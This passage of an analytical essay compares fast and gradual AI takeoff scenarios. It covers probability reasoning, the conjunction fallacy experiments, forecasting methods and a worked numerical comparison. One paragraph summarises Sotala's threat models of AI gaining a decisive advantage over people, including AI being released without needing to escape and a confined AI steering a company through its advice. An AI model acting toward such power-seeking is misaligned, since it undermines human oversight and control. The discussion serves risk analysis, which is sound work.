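Their method can also miss cases where a good result at one step makes up for a poor one at another. If five independent quantities each have an even chance of being above average, all five will be above average only 1 time in 32. But if the quantities vary symmetrically, their total will be above average half the time. In a fast takeoff, very efficient software could make up for a shortage of chips. In a gradual one, strict regulation could keep economic change slow even if research bottlenecks were weak. An estimate that sets a separate minimum for each quantity rules out these combinations.

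In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky also warns against the opposite mistake of treating evidence for one part of a story as support for the whole. METR's finding that AI has sped up research at Anthropic, for example, supports one part of *AI 2027* but is weak evidence on whether AI will seize power. The slow spread of electric motors supports the normal-technology view's claim about adoption, but not the claim that AI research will run short of computing power.

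### Routes

Each additional route to an outcome makes the outcome more probable, even though the route adds assumptions. Suppose a scenario has two independent routes, each with three independent assumptions at a probability of 0.80. Each route then has a probability of about 0.51, and the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.49², or about 0.76. A rival scenario with one route and two such assumptions has a lower probability, 0.64, although it has only two assumptions in total and the first has six.

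In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Kaj Sotala (2016) uses this reasoning to answer the complaint that stories about AI catastrophe need too many things to go wrong in sequence. He describes four ways for AI to gain a decisive advantage over people. Computing power might build up until someone finds an algorithm that can use it, suddenly making thousands or millions of AIs affordable. AI might design faster chips, run on them and design the next generation sooner. It might also design more intelligent successors. Finally, people might gradually hand over more of the economy to AI because automation is profitable. Any one of these could be enough, and they can also happen together.

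*Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) applies the same idea to other steps. An AI that was exceptionally good at cyberattacks or biological weapons could be dangerous without being superintelligent. It might not need to escape either, because its owners could release it for profit or out of misplaced confidence in its safety. A company could also keep an AI officially confined but follow all its advice, because the advice had never been wrong and nobody wanted to risk their job by ignoring it.

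These arguments imply that catastrophe is more probable than any single story suggests, but not that takeoff will be fast. Three of Sotala's four routes involve a sudden gain in power and the other is gradual, so we have to sort them by speed before comparing fast and gradual takeoff. A fast takeoff could come from software alone, from software and chips improving together, or from an undiscovered kind of AI. Each of these has its own obstacles, and one that blocks the software-only route might leave the others open.

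Routes are rarely independent. If two routes each have a probability of 0.30, the probability that at least one succeeds is 0.30 if they always succeed or fail together, and 0.60 if they can never both succeed. Sotala's three routes to a sudden takeoff all need general AI first, and success in one can help the others, so they add less to the total probability than independent routes would.

Listing many routes to an outcome can make it seem too likely, just as listing many stages can make it seem too unlikely. Ten independent routes with a probability of 0.10 each have a combined probability of 0.65. If the true probability of each is 0.03, the combined probability is only 0.26, yet most people would struggle to tell a 3 percent chance from a 10 percent one. A believer in fast takeoff could make this mistake by listing many possible breakthroughs, as could a sceptic by listing many possible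 bottlenecks.

### Complements

If "gradual" only means "not fast", its probability is one minus that of a fast takeoff, and the number of assumptions behind it is irrelevant. Suppose software is the only route to a fast takeoff, and its four assumptions are independent, with a probability of 0.70 each. A fast takeoff then has a probability of 0.24, and "gradual" has a probability of 0.76.

A gradual takeoff in the fuller sense is only part of that 0.76. It requires that AI keeps improving, that governments don't stop it and that firms put it to use. If each condition has a probability of 0.80, given no fast takeoff and that the earlier conditions hold, a gradual takeoff has a probability of 0.39 (0.76 × 0.80³). The remaining 0.37 covers stagnation, a lasting pause and other outcomes, such as AI that improves for years but is little used outside the laboratory.

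Proponents of gradual takeoff therefore cannot assign the whole 0.76 to a particular future, such as one in which AI spreads as electricity did. Proponents of fast takeoff could make the same mistake by defining "fast" as "not gradual" and counting a stalled or moderately quick takeoff as fast. In a fair comparison, both scenarios are equally specific and the other outcomes have their own share of the probability.

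### Simplicity in statistics and philosophy

Scientists do often prefer simpler theories, which seems to support counting assumptions. But "simpler" has several meanings, and two of them point in opposite directions. Sober shows this with two equations for the relationship between x and y:

y = a + bx

y = a + bx + cx²

The straight line is simpler in the statistician's sense because it has two adjustable parameters, a and b, while the curve has three. But the line assumes more, since it is the curve with c fixed at exactly zero. Every straight line also belongs to the family of curves, so an answer cannot be more probable as a straight line than as a member of that larger family. For this reason, the philosopher Karl Popper objected to giving simpler equations higher probabilities.

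Statisticians penalise extra parameters because a flexible model can fit accidents in the data and then predict new data badly. The Akaike information criterion scores a model by the logarithm of the probability that its best-fitting version gives to the data, minus the number of parameters, k:

score = log(likelihood) − k

Under Akaike's rule, an extra parameter is worth adding only if it makes the data at least 2.7 (e¹) times as probable. The Bayesian information criterion instead subtracts log(n)/2 from the log-likelihood for each parameter, where n is the number of observations. With 100 observations, an extra parameter must therefore make the data at least ten times as probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one way to reconcile the two rules: Akaike's is meant for accurate prediction and the Bayesian one for probable truth.

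An extra parameter lets a model fit more possible outcomes, whereas an extra premise rules some out. Nobody adjusts a premise such as "No government will pause AI development" to fit data. It lowers a scenario's probability to the extent that it might be false, not because of overfitting. A fixed penalty for each premise would be too large for one that is almost certain and too small for one that is doubtful.

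The dispute over the length of tasks that AI can complete shows how counting parameters differs from counting assumptions. An ordinary exponential has two parameters, the starting length and the doubling time. The accelerating curve in the 2025 model behind *AI 2027* adds a third, the percentage by which each doubling time is shorter than the last. A statistician would want clear evidence before adding it. But insisting on the exponential means assuming that this percentage is exactly zero, and a forecaster who leaves it open allows for doubling times that get shorter or longer. The gradual side can therefore claim fewer parameters and that forecaster can claim fewer assumptions, but neither count shows what the percentage is.

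Simplicity can be evidence when there is a specific reason to expect it. In another of Sober's examples, two students looking over a lake both report seeing a boat with a red sail. They may be looking at the same object or at two different ones. Suppose that a tenth of the objects on the lake are boats with red sails, and that a student has a 90 percent chance of reporting one when looking at one and a 1 percent chance otherwise. The matching reports are then about eight times as probable if both students are looking at the same object. But if each student picks an object at random from 20 on the lake, the odds against their picking the same one are 19 to 1. Two separate objects are therefore still more probable, although a single object is simpler and makes the reports more likely.

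*When Is Parsimony a Virtue?* (Huemer, 2009) examines four accounts of why simplicity is a virtue in empirical science and finds that none carries over naturally to two well-known disputes in philosophy. Anyone who prefers a takeoff scenario for its simplicity also needs a reason that applies to takeoffs. The standard growth model does not provide one, because it describes accelerating and slowing progress with the same equation and the same two parameters, λ and β. Only the parameter values differ, so the statistical penalty for the number of parameters is the same for both.

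## Experiments on how people judge detailed scenarios

Adding an assumption to a scenario can make it seem more probable, although it can never raise the scenario's actual probability. Psychologists have tested this with questions about strangers, patients and international crises. They have also found other biases that could distort how people judge takeoff scenarios, some favouring a fast takeoff and others a gradual one.

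### Details that make an outcome seem likelier

In the best-known experiment, from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a fictional woman called Linda, who is outspoken, studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The longer description cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85 percent of the students chose it. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

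Expertise did little to prevent the mistake. When people ranked eight statements about Linda, doctoral students with advanced training in statistics made it almost as often as students with none (85 versus 89 percent). Physicians did no better in their own field. One question described a patient with a blood clot in the lung, which typically causes shortness of breath but not partial paralysis. Across five such questions, an average of 91 percent of physicians ranked a typical and an atypical symptom together as more probable than the atypical symptom alone. Training helped only when the comparison was obvious. Of 64 graduate students who had studied statistics and rated just the two key statements about Linda, 36 percent made the mistake.

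Tversky and Kahneman also tested forecasts. In July 1982, they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The second group's average was more than three times as high. Two other questions, one of which went to students, gave smaller differences:

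| Outcome | Added cause | Average estimate for the outcome alone | Average estimate with the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

Each forecaster saw only one version, so, as Yudkowsky points out in *Conjunction Fallacy*, nobody could have taken the shorter version to mean a suspension without an invasion. But this also means that no individual forecaster was inconsistent. Mentioning Poland may have reminded one group of a cause the other had not considered, in which case the lower estimate was too low. The two averages cannot both be right, but the experiment does not show which one was wrong.

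Tversky and Kahneman suspect that the effect was smaller for oil because a fall in consumption already makes people think of higher prices. If so, a detail raises people's probability estimates most when it supplies a plausible cause they would not have thought of on their own.

### Why details persuade

Tversky and Kahneman propose that people judge probability by representativeness, meaning how well an outcome matches their mental picture of the person or process behind it. A separate group of 88 students ranked the statements about Linda by how closely she resembled a typical member of each category. Their average rankings correlated almost perfectly (0.98) with other people's rankings by probability. Feminism fits Linda, so a statement that mentions it matches her better, even though it describes fewer women.

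A causal link between two things can also lead people to rate the combination as more likely than one of its parts. Researchers told students about a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58 percent thought he was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When the question instead combined one man's heart attack with another man's age, only 29 percent made the mistake. Scenarios may invite the same mistake because each event in them usually seems to cause the next.

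Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they warn against using them as the main way to estimate probability. One reason is that scenarios lead people to favour outcomes that follow from a series of likely steps, such as the success of a plan. The plan's failure may be equally probable, but it can happen in many ways that each seem unlikely.

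### The dispute over wording

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer rejected much of this research. In *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991), he argued that most of the reported errors do not violate probability theory, and that they disappear when experimenters distinguish the probability of a single event from how often something happens.

Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, tested whether people interpret "probability" in the mathematical sense. They gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich, and 15 made the usual mistake. The students then had to explain what "probability" meant in the problem to an imaginary non-native speaker. Only 7 of their 39 explanations were mathematical, while many used words such as "possibility" or "conceivability". "Feminist bank teller" is a sensible answer if the question is which description is more believable.

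Changing the question also made the mistake less common. When students first judged how typical Linda was of each category, the share who made the mistake fell from 88 to 59 percent. Among students who reasoned aloud, it fell from 82 to 27 percent. In another study, 20 students estimated how many of 200 women like Linda were bank tellers, how many were active feminists and how many were both, and none made the mistake. When these students explained the word "frequency" in the same way, 54 of their 55 explanations were mathematical.

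Wording explains the Linda result better than it explains the forecasts. The forecasters in Istanbul chose from a scale of percentages, which left less room to read "probability" as "believability". Tversky and Kahneman also found the mistake in a bet that never mentioned probability. Students chose a sequence of colors and could win $25 in real money if it appeared in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Of 125 students, 65 percent chose green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red, although the longer sequence contains the shorter one.

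Hertwig and Gigerenzer's finding matters for takeoff even if people who misread the question are reasoning well. If someone is asked how probable an intelligence explosion is but judges how believable the story sounds, their answer is not a probability.

### A joint experiment and its replication

Daniel Kahneman thought people avoided the mistake in frequency questions mainly because they saw both descriptions and noticed that one included the other. Ralph Hertwig thought that when separate groups saw one description each, some people took "bank tellers and feminists" to mean everyone in either category, as in "we invited friends and colleagues". They tested this together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001). They asked separate groups how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a single description.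 Hertwig predicted that the clearer phrase "bank tellers and are feminists" would remove the effect, and Kahneman predicted that it would not.

Two decades later, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the test online with 1,032 people, having registered their plans in advance. The average estimates for Linda were:

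| Experiment | Other categories judged alongside | Bank tellers | "Bank tellers and feminists" | "Bank tellers and are feminists" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mellers and colleagues, 1 | One | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Mellers and colleagues, 2 | None | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Mellers and colleagues, 3 | Five | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues | None | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

Kahneman's prediction held in the first and third experiments and Hertwig's in the second, which surprised them both. They agreed that comparing a description with other categories makes the effect more likely, but disagreed about why. Kahneman thought that people analyse a description more carefully when they see it alone. Hertwig noted that the five extra categories lowered the estimate for bank tellers but hardly changed the estimate for "bank tellers and are feminists", so the choice of categories could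 create the effect.

Hertwig's phrase had removed the effect when there were no extra categories. The replication also used no extra categories but still found the effect. This counts against Hertwig's explanation, which Tentori and Crupi had already disputed on theoretical grounds in *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again* (2011).

However, the effect did not appear for a second character, James, a rebellious college dropout from a bohemian family. People estimated that 18 of 100 men like James were Republicans and that 15 were Republicans and artists. An added detail therefore does not always make a description seem more likely, even when it fits the character. It would take an experiment on a particular AI scenario to find out whether its details have this effect.

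### Imagining an outcome

Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely, even when the prediction itself is no more detailed. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning, as reported in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*. Students who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than those who imagined Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's results did not differ.

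Asking some students to also explain the outcome they imagined made no further difference. Carroll attributes the effect to availability, the tendency to judge events as more likely when they come to mind easily. If so, a reader who pictures an intelligence explosion may find it more likely even if the explanation for it is poor.

Availability can also make people expect too little change. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes research on people living on flood plains, who worried about losses only up to the size of floods they had recently experienced and had trouble imagining larger ones. But it also describes how public discussion of hypothetical dangers from genetic engineering made those dangers seem more real, with the most frightening scenarios getting the most publicity. Someone who has lived through decades of steady economic growth might similarly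 expect too little change from AI, while someone who reads many takeover stories might overestimate the risk of a takeover.

### Listing causes and leaving them out

Listing the ways an event could happen differs from adding details to it. "An earthquake and a flood" is a narrower prediction than "a flood", but "a flood caused by an earthquake, a storm or anything else" is the same prediction in more words. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, found that such a list nevertheless raises an event's judged probability, while listing the ways its alternative could happen lowers it. In their theory, people weigh the support that comes to mind for each side:

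judged probability = support for the event / (support for the event + support for the alternative)

Suppose someone's support for a fast takeoff is 3 and their support for the alternative is 7, so they judge the probability of a fast takeoff to be 30 percent (3/10). If a list of possible breakthroughs raises the support for a fast takeoff to 5, the probability rises to 42 percent (5/12). If a list of bottlenecks instead raises the support for the alternative to 12, the probability falls to 20 percent (3/15). Either list can shift the probability without containing new evidence, but it can also improve the judgement by reminding people of real possibilities they had forgotten.

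The theory implies that the judged probabilities of an event and its alternative add up to 100 percent, but *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, reports totals both above and below that.

People also neglect causes that a list leaves out. In a 1978 study that Slovic and colleagues describe, students saw a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and estimated how many of every 100 failures each would cause. The full diagram had six named categories and one for "all other problems", to which students attributed about 8 failures. Another group saw a version without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief. The first group had attributed about 39 failures to those three branches, so the second group's figure for "all other problems" should have been about 47, but it was only about twice the first group's. Mechanics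 with an average of 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches. In a follow-up, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought cars were less likely to fail to start at all.

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978), the original report, also found that splitting one branch into two made it seem more important, while making the diagram more detailed had only small effects. A critic who divides "research bottlenecks" into computing power, data and hard tasks might therefore make them seem more important without any new evidence. The small effect of detail also gives reason to doubt that longer scenarios are always more persuasive.

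### Underestimating growth

Wagenaar and Sagaria reported in 1975 that people tend to underestimate exponential growth. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year and 512-fold in three years. Someone who expects the first year's gain to repeat each year would predict only a 22-fold increase over three years (1 + 3 × 7). This mistake would make a gradual takeoff seem too likely.

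Forecasters' records show that most of them underestimated recent AI progress, but not necessarily because they misjudged exponential growth. They may have understood the trend and expected it to slow, or failed to foresee reasoning models. Forecasters could also overestimate progress, because growth that looks exponential can level off.

### Applying the results to takeoff

In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky applies the conjunction fallacy to predictions about technology. He advises readers to treat every "and" in a forecast as lowering its probability and to ask how the forecaster knows each detail. For example, if someone predicts an arms race in nanotechnology after China rejects a treaty, readers should ask why it would be China. He suggests measuring the improbability of each claim in bits, where each bit halves the probability, and adding them up. A claim with a probability of 1/2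 adds one bit and a claim with a probability of 1/16 adds four, for a total of five bits, or a probability of 1/32. This sum is correct only if the claims are independent or if each probability already takes the earlier claims into account.

Yudkowsky also says that the forecasters in Istanbul should have cut their estimate for the longer prediction by a factor of at least four. For many other details, the right cut is much smaller. Adding a detail that has an 80 percent chance of being true given the rest of the scenario lowers the scenario's probability by only a fifth. Yudkowsky applies the earlier experiments to technological forecasts by argument, without testing how people judge such forecasts.

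*AI 2027* includes dates, named characters and events that each lead to the next, all of which could make its scenario seem more likely than it is. But it also describes AI automating AI research, a cause of fast takeoff that many readers may not have considered. Those readers may previously have underestimated the probability of a fast takeoff, just as the forecasters who were not reminded of Poland may have underestimated the probability of a diplomatic break.

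Gradual scenarios can be vivid too. The slow electrification of factories is a detailed story, and it is easy to imagine something similar happening again because it really happened. The experiments tested only the effects and subjects in the first two columns of the table below, so the applications to takeoff are inferences.

| Effect | Tested on | Could favour a fast takeoff | Could favour a gradual takeoff |
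|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting details raise judged probability | Personalities, symptoms, world events | A dated story of an intelligence explosion | A detailed story of slow adoption |
| Easily imagined outcomes seem likelier | An election, a football season | Vivid stories of sudden change | Familiar experience of slow change |
| Listing causes raises their total | Descriptions of the same event | Many possible breakthroughs | Many possible bottlenecks |
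| People neglect missing causes | Car failures | A plan that omits sources of delay | A list of obstacles that omits ways round them |
| People underestimate exponential growth | Growing quantities | – | Trends that seem slower than they are |

None of these biases shows that a scenario is false. Carter won the 1976 election, so imagining his victory moved Carroll's students towards the right answer. Similarly, if the evidence supports a 40 percent probability of a fast takeoff, and the vivid details in *AI 2027* raise someone's estimate from 20 to 35 percent, that estimate has become more accurate. Finding out what the evidence supports requires examining the assumptions themselves.

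## Methods for comparing scenarios more strictly

Knowing about these biases does not protect people from them, so planners and forecasters have devised procedures that force them to write down each judgement separately. A strict comparison of fast and gradual takeoff would have seven steps:

1. Define each outcome and set a date by which it either has or has not happened.
2. List the assumptions behind both scenarios at the same grain.
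3. Grade the evidence for each assumption.
4. Estimate the probability of each assumption, given that the earlier ones hold.
5. Vary these probabilities to find out which of them matter most.
6. Name observations that are more likely under one scenario than under the other.
7. Update the probabilities when the observations come in, and score the forecasts.

No existing tool covers all seven steps, and experimenters have tested only a few of the tools.

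### Defining the outcome

Chan and colleagues admit that turning their definition of an intelligence explosion into a precise test is tricky. Two forecasters could accept "years of progress in months" and still disagree about how many years it means and how to measure the progress.

The date a question specifies matters as much as the measure it uses. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, from the Modeling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR), which maps arguments about AI catastrophe, asks whether an intelligence explosion will eventually happen. Someone who expects one next year and someone who expects one in 2090 would both answer yes.

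Wording also determines which evidence is relevant. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) assumes that AI ability will not make large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually. It sets no limit on progress per year, so a fast but continuous takeoff would fit this assumption.

### Finding the assumptions

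MTAIR draws its model as an influence diagram, in which boxes stand for claims and arrows show which claims affect the probability of others. An arrow doesn't have to represent a cause. For example, the diagram has an arrow from the arrival date of human-level AI to the number of breakthroughs still missing, because if human-level AI arrives soon, that number was probably small.

The diagram has two routes to an intelligence explosion once AI reaches human level. The software route requires that improvements do not get steeply harder, that no ceiling lies just above human ability, and that progress depends mainly on intelligence rather than on slow physical processes. On the hardware route, AI designs better chips, which run more AI. A sudden jump near human level has separate causes, such as a large stock of spare chips or the addition of one missing part that makes the rest of a system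 work.

MTAIR summarises the public positions of three well-known debaters, and of a generic sceptic, as follows:

| Question | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will there be an intelligence explosion? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Will ability jump near human level without self-improvement? | Yes | No | No | No |
| How fast will the economy grow afterwards? | Ever faster, with no significant intermediate doublings | Ever faster, with intermediate doublings of about a year | Doubling in weeks to months | Doubling in years or longer |
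| Will many systems have comparable ability? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Yudkowsky and Christiano answer the first question the same way, so evidence of an explosion would count against Hanson but would not decide between the two of them. They disagree about jumps and about how widely ability will spread.

The diagram also shows how the assumptions depend on one another. The difficulty of improving AI near human level affects the number of breakthroughs still needed, the size of any jump and the speed of economic growth. A forecaster who misjudges that difficulty will therefore get all three wrong in related ways. But the boxes need clear definitions. MTAIR counts up to two new paradigms and nine smaller advances as "few" breakthroughs, yet it has not settled what a breakthrough is.

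Shah and colleagues instead list four background assumptions: AI can surpass people, powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, automated research could plausibly set off accelerating growth, and AI's abilities will not jump. They weigh the evidence for and against each one and explain how it affects their safety plans. A list of the claims alone would not show that the plans depend on them in different ways. The plans need acceleration only to be plausible, because they are precautions in case it happens. But they rely on there being no large jumps, since a jump could expose a flaw that tests on weaker systems had missed.

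In assumption-based planning, which James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed for the US Army, planners identify the "load-bearing" assumptions that a plan cannot do without and ask which could fail within the plan's lifetime. They then choose signposts that would warn of failure, shaping actions that make failure less likely, and hedging actions that prepare for it. For example, a government that plans to retrain workers once AI starts to displace them is assuming that years will pass between the first job losses and the last. A signpost might be a sharp rise in the share of AI research that AI does, and a hedge might be an income scheme that the government could start within weeks. The evidence for the method comes from case studies, not controlled trials. The method identifies fragile plans but does not estimate how likely they are to fail.

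Software can now look for assumptions in speech. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions from Lex Fridman's interview podcast. The models labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a cause, a definition or a value, and added premises that the argument needed but the speaker had not stated. Two people checked the results for a sample of thirty speakers.

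For 76 percent of the conclusions, speakers left at least one premise unstated. They stated more than 90 percent of their facts and forecasts but left about a third of their causal claims unstated. This matters for takeoff because many of the disputed assumptions are causal, such as the claim that more researchers bring faster progress.

Pessimistic conclusions about AI had 5.85 premises on average, against 5.47 for optimistic ones. Koçak and colleagues suggest that pessimists may have felt they had to argue at greater length, in which case the difference is weak evidence of who assumes more. The structure of an argument matters more than its length. The AI researcher Yann LeCun reached one optimistic conclusion by three parallel routes, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence is uncontrollable, reached a pessimistic one through a single nested argument.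 Refuting one premise could defeat Yampolskiy's whole argument but leave LeCun with two routes to his conclusion.

The method can show whether two people disagree, but not whether their premises are true. Opposing conclusions contradicted each other in 82 percent of the pairs about existential risk but only 37 percent of those about jobs.

### Grading the evidence

A simple scale can grade the evidence for each assumption at four levels: direct measurement, indirect data, theory and judgement alone. The grade depends on how directly the evidence bears on the assumption, so even precise data can get a low grade. For example, Anthropic's records measure how much code AI writes, but they are only indirect data on whether AI could run the whole research process.

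Sarma and colleagues grade the robustness of signals about when advanced AI will arrive. They give high ratings to trends in computing power and investment and to the shift of many forecasts towards earlier dates, a medium rating to the continuation of scaling laws, and low ratings to specific dates and economic forecasts. The ratings measure how consistent and independent the signals are, not how accurately they predict a date. Forecasters who read the same news and each other's work could all move their dates in the wrong direction.

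Comparisons should grade the reasoning as well as the data. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in May 2026, it objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility that AI might substantially speed up research before fully automating it. Evidence against full automation would therefore not rule out a large acceleration.

In analysis of competing hypotheses, a method Richards Heuer developed at the CIA, the analyst draws a grid with hypotheses along the top and evidence down the side, marks each cell as consistent or inconsistent, and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. The analyst can then see which evidence does not favour one hypothesis over another. For example, rapid gains on programming tests would be consistent with both a fast and a gradual takeoff, so they should not count as evidence for either.

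Experiments on the method have given mixed results. In a 2008 study by Paul Lehner and colleagues, it reduced the tendency to favour an initial view, but only among people with no professional experience of intelligence analysis. David Mandel and colleagues (2018) gave 50 intelligence analysts a problem with known probabilities. Analysts trained in the method were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate than those of the untrained analysts.

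One weakness is that counting inconsistent evidence resembles counting assumptions. Three reports based on the same company's data can fill three rows of the grid, though together they provide little more evidence than one.

### Conditional probabilities and consistency

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) shows how to ask for a conditional forecast. In a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, 8 experts and 10 superforecasters estimated the probability of a more than threefold acceleration if AI matched top human researchers on a range of AI research tasks by 2027. The condition separates doubt that AI will become so capable from doubt that it would matter, which a single question about takeoff would combine.

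Conditional answers have to agree with each other. Cross-impact analysis, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised in the 1960s, asks how the occurrence of each event would change the probability of every other event. The answers must satisfy this rule:

P(A) = P(A if B) × P(B) + P(A if not B) × P(not B)

Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.6 that AI will take over nearly all AI research by 2029. They give a sharp acceleration a probability of 0.5 if that happens and 0.05 if it does not. Their overall probability of a sharp acceleration must be 0.32 (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4). If they say it is 0.15, at least one of their four numbers is wrong.

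The check cannot show which number to change, and a consistent set of numbers can still be false. It also takes a lot of work, since eight assumptions require 56 judgements about how one affects another. But some experimental evidence supports enforcing consistency. When Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent and then averaged them across analysts, the error fell by 61 percent. Training in competing hypotheses had a much smaller effect. However, the task used in the experiment had a known answer.

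### Sensitivity and independent checks

A sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time and records how far the result moves. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) forecasts fully automated coding three to five years later than the AI Futures Project's previous model did. A large part of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. An input with this much influence deserves more scrutiny than one that moves the result by a month.

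Small models make such tests easier because they have few enough parameters to vary by hand. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR published a simplified version of the AI Futures model with eight parameters. It predicted that AI would do 99 percent of AI research and development by about 2032. A simplified model can reveal an influential input, but it is not an independent check on assumptions it inherits from the original.

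Sarma and colleagues found that nobody had systematically replicated or stress-tested two of the most influential forecasting models, Cotra's 2020 model of when advanced AI will arrive and Davidson's 2023 model of takeoff. In April 2026, they called for outside teams to validate such models by challenging their core assumptions, publishing sensitivity analyses and comparing predictions with events as they happen. The teams would work in several places, including universities, governments and civil society, and would be independent of the organisations whose futures they are predicting.

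### Observations that separate the scenarios

Chan and colleagues propose that companies report standard indicators to governments and outside auditors. Some would help estimate how likely an intelligence explosion is, and others would help detect the start of one. The table adds the readings each scenario makes more likely, which are inferences from the growth models.

| Indicator | More likely in a fast takeoff | More likely in a gradual one |
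|---|---|---|
| Returns to research effort, from spending on people, experiments and automated researchers | r above 1 on a fixed stock of chips | r below 1 |
| Limits from computing power, data, hard tasks and training time | Progress continues when one of them is scarce | Progress slows |
| Share of research contributions that AI makes | Rises, and the pace of progress rises too | Rises, but the pace stays level |
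| Gains in the efficiency of algorithms | Each doubling takes less time | Doublings take as long as before, or longer |

A third set of indicators concerns human control. It covers how a company decides to use a system more widely, what part AI plays in important research decisions, who oversees it and what has gone wrong. These indicators would help governments manage either kind of takeoff but would provide little evidence of its speed.

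Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasters who expect a long wait should revise their assumptions once AI automates more than half of AI research or completes software projects lasting several weeks. But like Naam, they warn that more automation may only keep progress at its present pace, so a rise in automation would not by itself show which scenario is right.

People can agree on a threshold in advance and still disagree about whether anyone has crossed it. Anthropic's safety policy of July 2026 set a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". It is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if the cause is plausibly AI and not growth in other inputs. In November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra read METR's report as showing that Anthropic had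 already met it. People could dispute the baseline, whether AI was the cause, and what counts as expecting such progress, so a stricter test would also specify which data to use and who decides.

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree choose together which observations would test their views. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one in 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. After eight weeks, the worried group's median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was still about 20 percent, and the sceptics' was about 0.1 percent. The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. Even the answer to the best question would have narrowed the gap by only about one percentage point on average. The collaboration was about catastrophe, not takeoff speed, but it shows that people can understand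 each other's reasons and still find almost no near-term evidence that would reduce their disagreement.

### A worked comparison

All the probabilities in this example are illustrative. A fast takeoff means that, before the end of 2030, the top score on Epoch AI's capabilities index rises by 70 points within twelve months, which would take five years at the recent pace of 14 points a year. A gradual takeoff means that no such rise occurs, that the score rises by at least 6 points every year, and that US labour productivity grows by an average of at least 3 percent a year from 2028 to 2030. Anything else counts as a third outcome. Because the definitions use a fixed end date, a takeoff that turned fast in 2031 could count as gradual.

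The example treats software as the only route to a fast takeoff. Each probability is conditional on the earlier claims on the same side being true. The last column shows the odds of a gradual takeoff against a fast one at the low and high ends of the range.

| Assumption | Evidence | Probability | Range | Gradual-to-fast odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | | | | |
| AI does nearly all the research at one company | Indirect data | 0.60 | 0.40–0.80 | 3.1 to 1.4 |
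| AI speeds up research faster than ideas get harder to find | Indirect data | 0.60 | 0.40–0.80 | 3.1 to 1.4 |
| Experiments do not run short of computing power | Indirect data, conflicting | 0.60 | 0.20–0.90 | 6.6 to 1.2 |
| Training time and tasks left to people do not cap the pace | Theory | 0.70 | 0.40–0.90 | 3.7 to 1.5 |
| **Gradual** | | | | |
| At least one of the four assumptions above fails | Follows from the rows above | 0.85 | – | – |
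| AI keeps improving anyway | Indirect data | 0.90 | 0.80–0.97 | 1.8 to 2.1 |
| Firms and regulators let AI into most of the economy | Indirect data | 0.60 | 0.30–0.85 | 1.0 to 2.8 |
| The effects show in productivity by 2030 | Judgement alone | 0.65 | 0.35–0.85 | 1.1 to 2.6 |

Multiplying each side gives:

fast: 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.70 ≈ 0.15

gradual: 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.65 ≈ 0.30

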